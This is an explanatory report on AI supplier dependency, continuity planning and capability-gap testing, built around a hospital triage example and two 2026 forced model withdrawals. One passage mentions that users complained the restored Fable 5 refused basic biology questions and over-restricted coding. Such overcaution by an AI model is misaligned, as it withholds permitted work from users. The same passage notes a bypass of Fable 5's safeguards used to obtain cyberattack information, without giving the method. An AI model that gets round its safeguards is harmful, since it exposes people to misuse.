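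The main risk is that no capacity will be available when the hospital asks for it. Microsoft says its reserved capacity changes throughout the day and may not be there when a customer needs it, so it recommends a permanent deployment. If a government suspended a popular model, thousands of its users might look for a replacement on the same morning. The hospital can prepare better for a retirement its supplier has announced. Google has sold reserved capacity for one week at a time, with a start date up to two weeks ahead, which would suit a planned move but not a sudden loss.

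Several organisations could also share a reserve. Suppose ten hospitals each pay $300,000 for one running twin that can serve any one of them at a time. That price includes each hospital's own connections and tests, and a transfer takes a day. If each hospital loses its primary for an average of nine days a year and the losses are independent, a hospital that needs the reserve has about a 20% chance of finding it already in use. But if all ten use the same primary and its maker withdraws it, they all need the reserve on the same day, and each has a one-in-ten chance of getting it.

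Using the same invented losses as before:

| Reserve | Yearly cost per hospital | Yearly value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot twin | $0.86m | $1.01m | +$0.15m |
| Cold twin, ready in five days | $0.18m | $0.73m | +$0.55m |
| Shared, independent losses | $0.30m | $0.76m | +$0.46m |
| Shared, all lose the same primary at once | $0.30m | $0.10m | −$0.20m |

With these numbers, the cold twin is the best choice, even though it does nothing for the first five days. A hot twin would be better if most of the harm came in those five days and the hospital had no other way to prevent it. The shared reserve makes sense mainly for hospitals that use different primaries, or that worry more about their own servers failing than about losing a supplier. Each hospital would still have to test the reserve on its own patients, because a twin that works well in a children's hospital may be poor at triaging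 the elderly.

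## Two forced replacements in 2026

The losses in that comparison were invented, but two withdrawals in 2026 provide some real evidence. The US Defense Department told its staff and contractors to stop using Anthropic's Claude models, and a government order led Anthropic to switch off two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all its customers. Both cases test the third premise in the argument for a twin, that another system can do the job well enough and soon enough.

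### The order to remove Claude

The Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that his department would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a legal label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive military systems. He allowed up to six months for the change.

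Sources give different dates for the designation because it happened in stages. Hegseth's formal determination is dated 3 March, Anthropic received his letter on 4 March, and the department announced the decision, "effective immediately", on 5 March (Toropin, Associated Press, 2026). The best date is 3 March, which the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, also gives.

Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, then ordered every part of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates her memo to 6 March, but the California court, which had the department's own file, gives 5 March. Counting from 5 March, the 180 days ended on 1 September, a few days after Hegseth's six-month period.

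Only Davies could grant exemptions. She would consider them for mission-critical work that directly supported national security operations and "where no viable alternative exists". The unit also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. An exemption request resembles a capability-gap record, except that units had to identify the gaps after losing the right to use the system rather than before. It is unclear whether Davies granted any exemptions.

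### What the department had built on Claude

Claude was the only AI model on the department's classified systems in February, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic's Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm*, so the department had no twin in place. Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT were available only on unclassified systems. Elon Musk's xAI had recently signed an agreement to provide Grok for classified work, but sources doubted that Grok was an equivalent substitute.

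A source told CBS News that Claude mainly sifted and summarised large numbers of intelligence reports. The military was using it in the war with Iran, which began the day after Hegseth's announcement. Retired Admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days. This made replacing Claude urgent, although it was not connected to any weapons. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes it as more like a chatbot on top of existing software.

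Staff and contractors had built a lot around the model. The department's main platform for organising intelligence is Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters, in a report published by Military Times, that it used prompts and workflows built with Claude Code. One source said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software for another model. Some Pentagon staff would also lose agents they had built for searching data.

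Any replacement also needed approval. According to the California court, cloud providers and the department run security tests and independent evaluations before each new Claude model can enter operational use, so an earlier model's approval doesn't carry over to a later one. Anthropic had been cleared to support top-secret work only after 18 months of vetting.

### Predictions and what happened

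People involved in the change had very different expectations:

| Who | What they expected | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth | A "seamless transition" in no more than six months | US District Court for the Northern District of California |
| A source close to Palantir | Swapping one model for another would be simple | Scientific American |
| An IT contractor | Recertifying systems built on Claude could take months | Military Times |
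| Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security | Certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one | Military Times |

These predictions concern different parts of the job, so they conflict less than they seem to. Engineers can install a new model quickly, but someone must still approve it and rebuild the workflows.

Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that the department would need more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products in use in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). Some units moved sooner. On 20 March, a Marine Corps colonel told the defence publisher Janes that the Corps would not use Claude in Maven.

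By 1 May, the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems, according to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. On 8 June, it was still testing possible replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

On 10 September, the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, does not say whether the 90% refers to systems, users or tasks. On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the department had "ceased the use of Anthropic products". MyJoyOnline carried the BBC's report as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company,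 BBC told*. The department gave MeriTalk the same statement, which appears in *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk*.

The change therefore took up to 220 days from Hegseth's announcement, about five weeks past his deadline but much less than 12 to 18 months. This doesn't prove Saunders wrong, because he was talking about one kind of replacement, and the department hasn't shown that every task Claude did now has an approved successor.

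The accounts of Maven also conflict. Michael said that all the Palantir work, including Maven, had moved "months ago". But multiple people told the BBC that Claude was embedded in Maven, and people familiar with the matter said the department was still using it in the week before the October statement, including for military operations against Iran. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to describe the change as a success, while the BBC's sources were mostly anonymous. Perhaps Palantir had moved its main workflows while some users kept access by another route, or Davies had exempted some of the work. Either way, people apparently still found Claude useful enough to keep after the deadline.

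Kahn told the BBC that the delay showed these systems were not "plug and play". Kahn is probably right, but engineering difficulties explain only part of the 220 days. Military Times reported that some staff were deliberately slow to replace Claude, and that one federal agency's chief information officer planned to delay in the hope of a settlement.

They had some reason to expect one, because the order might not last. On 27 August, the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld a separate designation under another law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. An organisation that believes its primary may return has less reason to pay to rebuild everything for a substitute.

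### What the department lost in the meantime

The evidence is anecdotal. One Pentagon official told Reuters that staff had gone back to doing some of Claude's tasks by hand, such as querying large datasets with Microsoft Excel. In Shelby's terms, those tasks were degradable. Staff could continue the work in Excel, but the official didn't say how much slower it was or how many more mistakes they made. Losing Claude Code frustrated software developers, although another senior official said they shouldn't have relied on a single tool.

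Opinions of the substitutes differ. An IT contractor complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same query. In September, Michael said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both. Both accounts could be accurate, since the models had changed in the months between them. A substitute that is inadequate in March may be good enough by September, which is a reason to repeat the comparison.

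Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. Most of that difference may not be due to the model. The official complained that GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox. Claude would have had the same limits on that platform. To measure any loss from changing models, the department would need to give the old and new models the same tasks and tools.

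The department could also lose accuracy without noticing. Operators who have used one model for months learn which of its answers need a second look. Kahn worries that people will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes new ones. Suppose the triage nurses know that their assistant underrates the urgency of breathless patients, and they correct half of those errors. If the backup instead underrates confused elderly patients, the nurses might correct almost none of its errors. More wrong ratings would then reach patients after the switch, even if the two systems had the same error rate.

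### Agencies that stopped at once

Many civilian agencies didn't wait six months. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude on the day of Trump's announcement, and the Treasury was without Anthropic's models within about a week. On 2 March, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", according to the California court. The department had rolled out Claude to its workforce less than three months earlier. These cases don't show how long it takes an agency to replace a model after blocking it.

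HHS also shows how hard it can be to judge a claim that no alternative exists. In October, it announced a plan to buy Claude services without competition, saying only Claude could meet its needs. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* lists those needs, which include chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, said these sounded like fairly general chatbot services and suspected HHS simply wanted to avoid the trouble of switching.

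Tillipman's suspicion seems reasonable. The Food and Drug Administration, part of HHS, had begun moving its Elsa chatbot from Claude to Gemini earlier in the year. Elsa may have been easier to move than the department's other uses, and the notice sought only temporary continuity until a competition. But to establish that no alternative exists, HHS would have to test other models on its tasks and separate the tasks they can't do from those that would only be inconvenient to set up again.

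### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 worldwide on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on its own staff. The government issued the order under export-control rules, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology.

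CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that day to be sure of complying, instead of trying to separate users by nationality. An American company with only American employees still lost access, because it used the same service as the people the order covered.

Mythos 5 could not have served as a backup for Fable 5. They are the same underlying model, with some of the safeguards removed in Mythos 5, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig for companies that use AI. Anthropic's other models stayed available because the order named only these two. The most obvious fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, which many customers had presumably been using the week before. Customers could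 also use models from other companies.

The suspension ended in stages, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI. On 26 June, the government allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to selected government organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own platforms on 1 July and to those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon afterwards. Most users had been without Fable 5 for about 19 days, after having it for three.

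### What customers could switch to, and what they found

Companies received plenty of advice about switching, but there is little evidence of the results. Greenberg Traurig told companies to look for every internal tool that called one of the suspended models, including software that automatically adopts the latest model. It also advised them to check whether their validation procedures, promises to customers or industry rules required a review before they sent the work to another model. A company with strict rules might be unable to use Opus 4.8 even if it was available immediately.

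Neither the law firm nor DeepLearning.AI reports a company's error rate, lost hours or rebuilding costs before and after a switch. The suspension therefore shows that alternatives existed, but not how good they were. A useful record would include the time until the substitute was running, the time until someone approved it, and its results on the same cases as Fable 5.

If the hospital had moved its triage assistant from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 on release day, it could have switched back on 12 June, provided it had kept the old prompts, connections and test results. But it could hardly have tested Fable 5 properly in three days, so it should not have relied on the new model yet. A cautious hospital would probably still have been using Opus 4.8 and would have lost nothing.

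Fable 5 had also changed when it came back. Anthropic had added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity questions and sent them to the less capable Opus 4.8. The company acknowledged that some routine coding tasks would also be sent to Opus 4.8, and said it would try to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests. Some users complained that the model refused basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. These complaints are anecdotal, and nobody involved seems to have compared the June and July versions systematically.

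Anthropic's own account of the rerouting is still enough to make old test results doubtful. A company that tested Fable 5 in June could now receive some answers from a different model, so it would need to revalidate.

### Would a substitute have had the same problem?

Anthropic believed the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It said it had reviewed a demonstration of the method, which revealed a few minor, previously known software vulnerabilities. It also said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.8 could do the same.

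If this is true, the obvious substitutes shared the property that prompted the order. A customer who moved to GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8 had a working system only because the government chose not to apply the same standard to those models. Anthropic warned that applying it across the industry would essentially stop all frontier companies from releasing new models. If the government had done that, a twin from another maker would have given little protection.

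The government treated the bypass as a national security matter and acted after Amazon researchers used Fable 5 to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. Anthropic says the order contained no specific details of the concern. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress" and that Anthropic was committed to working with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards against the risk the Amazon researchers had found.

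Anthropic had a strong interest in making the problem look small. Even if its comparison is accurate, it covers only what the demonstration produced. A better attacker might use the same bypass to find much more serious flaws than the minor ones in that test, and Fable 5 might then go well beyond GPT-5.5. To settle this, independent testers would have to give both models the same difficult targets, using the bypass on Fable 5, and compare the worst results.

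The Defense Department withdrew Claude for a different reason, a dispute over which uses Anthropic would allow. The California court notes that the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The substitutes therefore only had to come from companies that accepted the department's terms. But OpenAI, which at first agreed to unrestricted lawful use, responded to a backlash by adding limits on surveillance like those Anthropic had wanted, according to Scientific American. If the department had objected to those limits too, it might have had to replace OpenAI as well.

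### Why one change took months and the other could take hours

| | Defense Department and Claude | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Six months, though the department overran | None, with access ending the same day |
| What the order covered | All Anthropic products | Two models |
| Depth of integration | Workflows, agents and habits built up since 2024 | Three days of general use for Fable 5 |
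| Approval burden | Security tests and evaluation of every new model | Varied, from none to a full internal review |
| Nearest fallback | Other companies' models, or manual work | Opus 4.8 |
| Capability lost | Some analysis and coding tools, with no published measurement | Whatever Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8, with no published measurement |
| Length | Up to 220 days to stop using Claude | About 19 days until Fable 5 returned |

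The figures in the last row measure different things. The 19 days are the time until Anthropic restored Fable 5, though a customer might have switched to Opus 4.8 within hours. The department took 220 days to stop using Claude.

The Defense Department had far more notice and still finished late, so notice alone was not enough. Deep integration and strict approval both slowed it down, but it's impossible to tell from this case which mattered more, because the department had both. The approvals seem to have taken at least several weeks, since the department started looking for replacements in March and was testing them in June. If the department had already approved a second model for classified work, it could have avoided much of that delay. But Palantir would still have had to rebuild Maven's workflows, unless it had been paying all along to keep them running on both models.

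The six months also let the department keep using Claude while it prepared a substitute. With that much notice, a hospital could get a cold standby ready before it lost the primary, so under the cost rule a hot twin is worth much more against a sudden order like the one in June.

An older model from the same maker was an adequate replacement in June, but it would have failed in February because the government acted against everything Anthropic made. A hospital that wants protection against both kinds of order needs the last approved version of its primary model and at least a tested contract with another company.

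## Recording capability gaps instead of assuming a substitute

After the order to remove Claude, Defense Department units that wanted to keep using it had to show that no viable alternative existed. A hospital can find out beforehand what its substitutes can't do. A capability gap is the measured difference between what a function requires and what the best available substitute delivers. A capability-gap record is a maintained list of these gaps, with the agreed response to each.

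A continuity plan whose only instruction is "switch to another model" assumes that the other model can do the job. Even a careful design can leave that assumption untested. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a military system in which every supplier's model is replaceable. The system converts each model's output into a common format, so engineers can change the model without rebuilding the parts that use its output. The paper suggests asking whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification.

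The common format would make switching faster, but a model can produce correctly formatted output and still rate a dying patient as non-urgent. The paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how well any substitute performs.

### What an entry contains

Suppose the hospital has tested another company's model on one part of triage, recognising sepsis, which is a life-threatening reaction to an infection. With invented figures, the entry might be:

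| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Give patients with sepsis an urgent rating |
| Required standard | At least 90% of them rated urgent |
| Longest tolerable loss | 15 minutes |
| Best candidate | The second company's model, in the version tested in March |
| Measured shortfall | 60% rated urgent, 30 percentage points short (95% interval 16–45) |
| Causes shared with the primary | Same patient records, same cloud host |
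| Degraded mode | A vital-signs rule, and a nurse checks anyone who may have an infection |
| Owner | Head of emergency nursing |
| New test due | 1 September, or after any change to either model, the prompts or the triage rules |

The format combines fields used by financial regulators, Shelby and Hudson, but none of them sets out the whole list.

The entry covers only one part of triage because a substitute may do most of the job well but fail at one dangerous part. The required standard should be based on what patients need, not on how well the primary performs. If the primary rates 95% of sepsis patients as urgent and a backup manages 91%, the backup is worse but still meets the standard, so there is no gap. If the primary manages only 85%, the hospital already has a problem while the primary is still running.

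The record could help an attacker. Anyone who reads this entry learns that disabling one cloud host could stop both models, and that sepsis patients would suffer if only the primary failed. The hospital can reduce this risk by limiting who can see each field. Everyone on shift needs a description of the degraded mode, preferably on paper, but few people need the list of shared causes. Even fewer need the test cases, which show exactly what kind of input misleads each model.

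### Testing the substitute on the same cases

To measure the shortfall, the hospital runs the primary and the candidate on the same past patients:

1. Staff choose the cases and name the critical subgroups before running either model.
2. Doctors agree on the right urgency level for each patient without seeing the models' answers.
3. Engineers run both models with the prompts, documents and tools they would have in real use.
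4. Staff count four outcomes: both right, only the primary right, only the candidate right, and both wrong.

Using the same patients means that neither model can look better because it happened to get easier cases. Suppose the hospital tests 500 patients, 40 of whom had sepsis:

| Outcome | All 500 | 40 with sepsis | 460 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 440 | 23 | 417 |
| Only the primary right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
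| Only the candidate right | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Primary's accuracy | 93.0% | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| Candidate's accuracy | 93.0% | 60.0% | 95.9% |

The two models are equally accurate overall. If b is the number of patients whom only the primary gets right, c the number whom only the candidate gets right, and n the total, the difference in accuracy and its approximate 95% interval are:

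(b − c) ÷ n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

For all 500 patients, this gives zero, plus or minus 2.8 percentage points. A hospital that looked only at this result might reasonably call the candidate a good substitute.

For the sepsis patients, the same formula gives a difference of 35 points, with an interval from 19 to 51. The recorded gap is the candidate's shortfall from the required 90%, not its difference from the primary. The candidate's 60% has an interval from about 45% to 74%, so the shortfall is between 16 and 45 points. The sample is small, but even the top of the interval is well below the standard.

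Doctors can also weight the errors by harm. Suppose they judge that underrating a patient with sepsis does 50 times as much harm as an ordinary wrong rating. The primary made 2 errors on sepsis patients and 33 on others, for a total of 2 × 50 + 33 = 133. The candidate made 16 and 19, for a total of 819.

The candidate's total harm exceeds the primary's by 686, with a 95% interval of about 300 to 1,070. The interval is D ± 1.96 × √(sum of d² − D² ÷ n), where d is the candidate's harm minus the primary's on each patient, D is the sum of these differences, and n is the number of patients. It is wide because it depends mostly on the 16 sepsis patients whom only one of the models got right.

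The hospital deliberately included extra sepsis patients, who make up 8% of the test. If they are only 2% of real patients, the candidate's accuracy would be 95.2%, compared with 92.9% for the primary. A random sample would therefore probably make the candidate look better. Even at 2%, the candidate does more harm than the primary if underrating a patient with sepsis is more than about four times as bad as an ordinary error.

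Testing on 40 patients is enough to expose a serious failure but not to show that a system meets a very high standard. A system that is right 90% of the time would get all 40 right only about 1.5% of the time, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the candidate meets the 90% standard. But a system that is right 98% of the time would get all 40 right about 45% of the time, so a perfect score would be weak evidence that the candidate meets a 99% standard.

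Naming the subgroups beforehand matters because some will look bad by chance. If staff compare the models on 20 subgroups and no real differences exist, about one subgroup will still show a significant difference at the 95% level. An unexpected bad result is a reason to test the models on more patients of that kind.

As with a twin, an update to either model can make the test results out of date. An old entry may then be worse than none, because people will mistake it for evidence. Each entry therefore has an expiry date and a list of events that trigger a new test. After that date, the hospital should treat the function as having no tested substitute.

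Repeating the test on 500 cases costs about $14 for each model at the earlier price of 2.75 cents a patient, and the doctors' answers stay valid unless the triage rules or medical knowledge change. The hospital should add some new patients each time, because engineers who adjust a prompt until it passes the old cases may not have improved it for other patients.

### Choosing which dependencies to test

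At the earlier rate of 45 minutes per record, the first test takes 375 hours of doctors' time for 500 records. A hospital with dozens of AI tools can't do this for all of them, so it needs a way to choose which ones to test.

Shelby offers one in his criticality–substitutability matrix. An organisation first lists the AI components behind each important service, including those inside purchased products, which are easy to miss. It then rates how critical each one is and decides whether it is substitutable, degradable or irreducible. The combination places it in one of four tiers:

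| Tier | Criticality | Class | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Assurance from the supplier, exit and continuity plans, board attention, and work to make the AI replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI, and rehearse the fallback |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it, and watch for it becoming more important |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Ordinary monitoring and change control |

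His descriptions of the tiers don't mention low-criticality dependencies that are degradable, which presumably belong in Tier 4.

Shelby calls Tier 1 "the danger zone". An organisation with a critical dependency and no fallback for it must either accept the exposure openly or spend money to reduce it. It could put an interface between its own software and the model, so that engineers can connect another supplier's model later, or keep a non-AI method in working order. The interface helps only if another model can do the work. An interface would let the hospital switch to the candidate quickly, but the candidate would still miss 40% of the sepsis patients.

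Tier 3 is easy to neglect. A tool that drafts routine letters may matter little today, but if staff begin to use it for urgent referrals, it becomes critical without anyone having decided this. Shelby also wants organisations to add up their exposure to each supplier. In one of his examples, the same supplier's model runs a customer-service assistant, several internal tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these is critical alone, but the firm would lose them all at once if the model became unavailable. A hospital could find such cases by sorting its record by supplier.

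An organisation normally sets each service's tolerance for disruption as a length of time. Shelby would also have it decide in advance how inaccurate a model can become before it counts as having failed. This limit is the required standard in the capability-gap record. He admits that an outside supplier's model, which may change without notice, is much harder to monitor than one the organisation hosts itself.

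The matrix's main weakness is that people can assign its classes without measuring anything. For example, a manager could call the triage assistant substitutable because another model has the same overall accuracy. Shelby acknowledges that the classes are qualitative and suggests a future score for how much effort and time a substitution would take. Such a score would be useful, but a substitute that is quick to install can still do the job badly. The matrix is better used to decide where to spend the 375 hours, and the paired test can then show whether the manager chose the right class.

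### Capability profiles from public benchmarks

The hospital also has to decide which models to test. Hudson's capability profiles, designed for banks, identify possible substitutes from published results:

1. Hudson sorts 452 public benchmarks into 41 work activities, such as "getting information", from a catalogue maintained by the US Department of Labor.
2. On each benchmark, Hudson compares every pair of models that have a score. The model with the higher score wins, and both ratings change by an amount that depends on how surprising the result was, as in chess.
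3. A benchmark counts for more if the best models still get different scores on it, if many models have taken it, and if recent models still do. Hudson gives each of these a value from 0 to 1 and multiplies them. With values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3, the weight is only 0.054.
4. Hudson rescales the ratings for each activity so that the average model scores 50 and the standard deviation is 10.
5. A model's rating in each of 38 areas of banking, such as payments, is the average of its ratings for the relevant activities.

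In step 2, the change in a model's rating is 32 × weight × (result − expected result), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If two models have equal ratings, the expected result is 0.5, so on a benchmark with a weight of 0.5, the winner gains 8 points and the loser drops 8 before the rescaling.

For each model a bank uses, the proposed substitute is the next-highest-rated model from a different company, if the drop in rating is acceptable. Hudson treats a drop of 2 points as very different from a drop of 10, which is one standard deviation. The ratings can also show that only one company's model is good enough for several important tasks. This approach goes further than Shelby's matrix because it identifies a substitute for each capability and quantifies the loss.

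However, the number is only as reliable as the public benchmarks it is based on, and none of them covers 17 of the 41 activities, including staffing and resolving conflicts. Trade banking and wholesale trading both depend on a single activity, analysing data or information, so each model gets the same rating for both. A bank therefore can't use the profiles to find out that a substitute is good at one and poor at the other.

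The hospital would have even more trouble. Hudson assigns 21 benchmarks to the activity "assisting and caring for others". Nine are versions of MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and only HealthBench and its harder version are specifically about health. This is no criticism of a tool designed for banks, but the hospital could learn very little about a system's ability to handle sepsis from a high rating for this activity.

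An average can hide a failure, as overall accuracy did in the triage test. Hudson's rating for regulation and compliance is the average of four activities, one of which is judging whether information meets a standard. Suppose a bank's primary has a rating of 55 on all four. A candidate with 60 on three of them and 32 on judging compliance averages 53. The bank would see a drop of only 2 points, although the candidate is 23 points worse at the activity that probably matters most. Hudson warns about this and recommends checking the individual activities.

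Even an accurate drop of 2 points is hard to interpret. The method counts only wins and losses, so beating another model by 0.1 percentage points counts as much as beating it by 20. The bank therefore can't convert the drop into extra errors per thousand customers. Hudson also reports that established models' ratings typically move by up to 2 points when recalculated with new data, so a difference this small may not last.

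The benchmark scores mix independent results with companies' own claims, which Hudson did not verify. Hudson tried four ways of weighting the benchmarks, and the rankings agreed closely, with correlations above 0.9. This suggests that the choice of weights matters little. But all four rankings used the same published scores, so their agreement is not evidence that the rankings predict performance inside a bank.

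The ratings also don't measure whether two models make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models are more likely to choose the same wrong answers, so if the primary is a leading model, picking the candidate with the closest rating could make shared mistakes more likely.

Hudson presents the profiles as a screening tool and expects a bank to test the shortlisted models on its own tasks. Screening this way can save a lot of work. The hospital could use similar ratings to choose three candidates from dozens, but it shouldn't record a difference in ratings as the measured shortfall.

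### What current rules require

Under DORA, the European Union requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for any technology service that supports a critical or important function. Article 28(8) covers both a supplier's failure and a decline in its service quality. The firm must be able to leave without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or harming the "continuity and quality" of its services to clients. It must identify alternatives, write a plan for moving to them, and test and review the plan.

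Article 29 requires a firm to consider, before signing a contract, whether the supplier would be hard to replace. The firm must weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers, but it doesn't have to keep a twin. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period during which the supplier continues the service while the firm moves elsewhere. The transition period is useful in a commercial dispute, but it helps little if a government has forbidden the supplier to provide the model.

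The European Union also requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Its templates for functions and services are the closest legal counterpart to a capability-gap record:

| Field in a gap record | What the two templates contain |
|---|---|
| Function | Name and identifier |
| Required standard | Nothing |
| Longest tolerable loss | Target recovery time in whole hours |
| Best candidate | Whether the firm has identified one, with its name optional |
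| Measured shortfall | Nothing, only one of four levels from "easily substitutable" to "not substitutable" |
| Shared causes | Nothing, though another template lists subcontractors |
| Degraded mode | Whether an exit plan exists |
| Owner | Nothing |
| New test due | Nothing, only the dates of the last criticality assessment and audit |

A bank with a fifteen-minute limit would have to enter one hour, the shortest time the form accepts. It could also mark its fraud model as easily substitutable and report that an alternative exists, and the form would be correctly completed even if the bank had never run the alternative on a payment. The register does help with shared causes, because a bank can use it to check whether two suppliers depend on the same subcontractor.

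In the UK, banks and insurers must identify their important business services, set the maximum disruption each could tolerate, and show that they can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. *SS2/21*, which sets out what the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) expects from firms that outsource work, also calls for continuity and exit plans. It distinguishes a planned exit from a "stressed" one, such as after a supplier's collapse. A backup supplier is one of several options, and the PRA doesn't rank them.

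The PRA comes closer than the EU to asking for a measured gap. It expects firms to define a successful exit by "measurable criteria such as costs, functionality, time" and their tolerance for disruption. It also expects them to review their plans when their own needs change or a promising new supplier appears, and these triggers resemble the ones in a gap record. In 2019 the PRA reviewed insurers' plans for losing a supplier that administers their policies. The good practices it found included assessing whether the service could be replaced and having evidence that someone had tested the key assumptions. But a firm could meet these expectations with one overall measure of functionality, which might hide a failure like the one on sepsis.

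The UK also has a regime for critical third parties. As Shelby explains, the Treasury can designate suppliers whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Bank of England and the two financial regulators published the rules in November 2024, and commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be among those designated. Closer supervision might make a supplier less likely to fail, but a bank would not learn from it how well another model does the bank's work.

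The US framework is voluntary and less specific. NIST's playbook for managing AI risk includes contingency processes for failures in high-risk AI systems from outside suppliers. It suggests "consideration of redundancy mechanisms" for vital systems but sets no standard for judging whether a redundant system is good enough. NIST's supplement on generative AI, in a copy on myctrl.tools, includes policies to "test and manage risks related to rollover and fallback". NIST is revising the main framework.

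None of the financial rules apply to the hospital. The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from HSCC, a US health-sector council, is more relevant. It lists fail-safe requirements for clinical AI among the areas that hospitals should control.

None of DORA, the PRA's statement or NIST's playbook requires an organisation to measure its substitute separately on each critical capability. A bank still has good reason to do so, because it would have difficulty showing that clients would get the same quality of service after a switch unless it compared the two models on the clients' own cases.

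### Responding to a gap

Recording a gap doesn't keep a service running when the primary fails. The entry on sepsis helps patients only if the hospital has already acted on it. Models Meet Money's *The Dependency Inside the Placement Decision*, an essay written after the suspension of Fable 5, recommends choosing a failure path for each use of AI. Some work can go to a weaker model or to people, and some can wait until the primary returns. A few tasks will stop, and managers should know beforehand which ones.

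One option is to accept the gap. This may be fine for a tool that drafts routine letters, but the numbers for sepsis are alarming. About 14 of the 720 patients who arrive each day (2%) have sepsis, and the candidate would underrate about five more of them than the primary does. If the hospital loses its primary for an average of nine days a year, as in the earlier example, the candidate would underrate about 45 more sepsis patients a year than the primary would have, unless someone else catches the errors.

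A record can also become an excuse for doing nothing. A manager who marks the gap as accepted every year meets the requirement without making anyone safer. To prevent this, the acceptance should expire when the next test is due, and someone senior to the entry's owner should have to renew it. The form should state how many patients the gap is expected to harm, since a reader can easily overlook a shortfall of 30 percentage points.

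Reducing what the backup has to do is often easier than finding a better model. During an outage, the candidate could rate only patients with no sign of infection, while nurses rate the rest. If a quarter of the 30 patients who arrive each hour have such signs, nurses would triage seven or eight an hour. One nurse could manage that at the unassisted rate of 10 an hour given earlier. But some patients with sepsis have no fever, so the hospital should check how many of the 40 test patients would have been sent to a nurse.

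The hospital can also limit what the AI may do on an ordinary day. Models Meet Money argues that a system should have no more authority than its fallback can handle. A worse substitute is easier to tolerate if the assistant only suggests a rating for a nurse to approve than if its ratings take effect automatically.

An organisation can respond to almost any gap by keeping people trained, provided it has enough staff and they get enough practice. The paired test can also make the training more specific. Nurses at the hospital could practise on the cases of the 16 sepsis patients whom the candidate underrated, so they know what to look for before a switch.

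The hospital might instead fund a partial backup, which covers only the part of the function where the candidate fails. Suppose a simple rule based on vital signs flags 12 of those 16 patients. Together, the candidate and the rule would rate 36 of the 40 as urgent, which is exactly the required 90%. But with so few patients, the true rate could be from about 77% to 96%, so the hospital needs to test the combination on new cases. It should also count false alarms. If the rule flags 10% of patients without sepsis, the doctors will receive about 70 extra urgent patients a day, which could delay treatment for the real emergencies.

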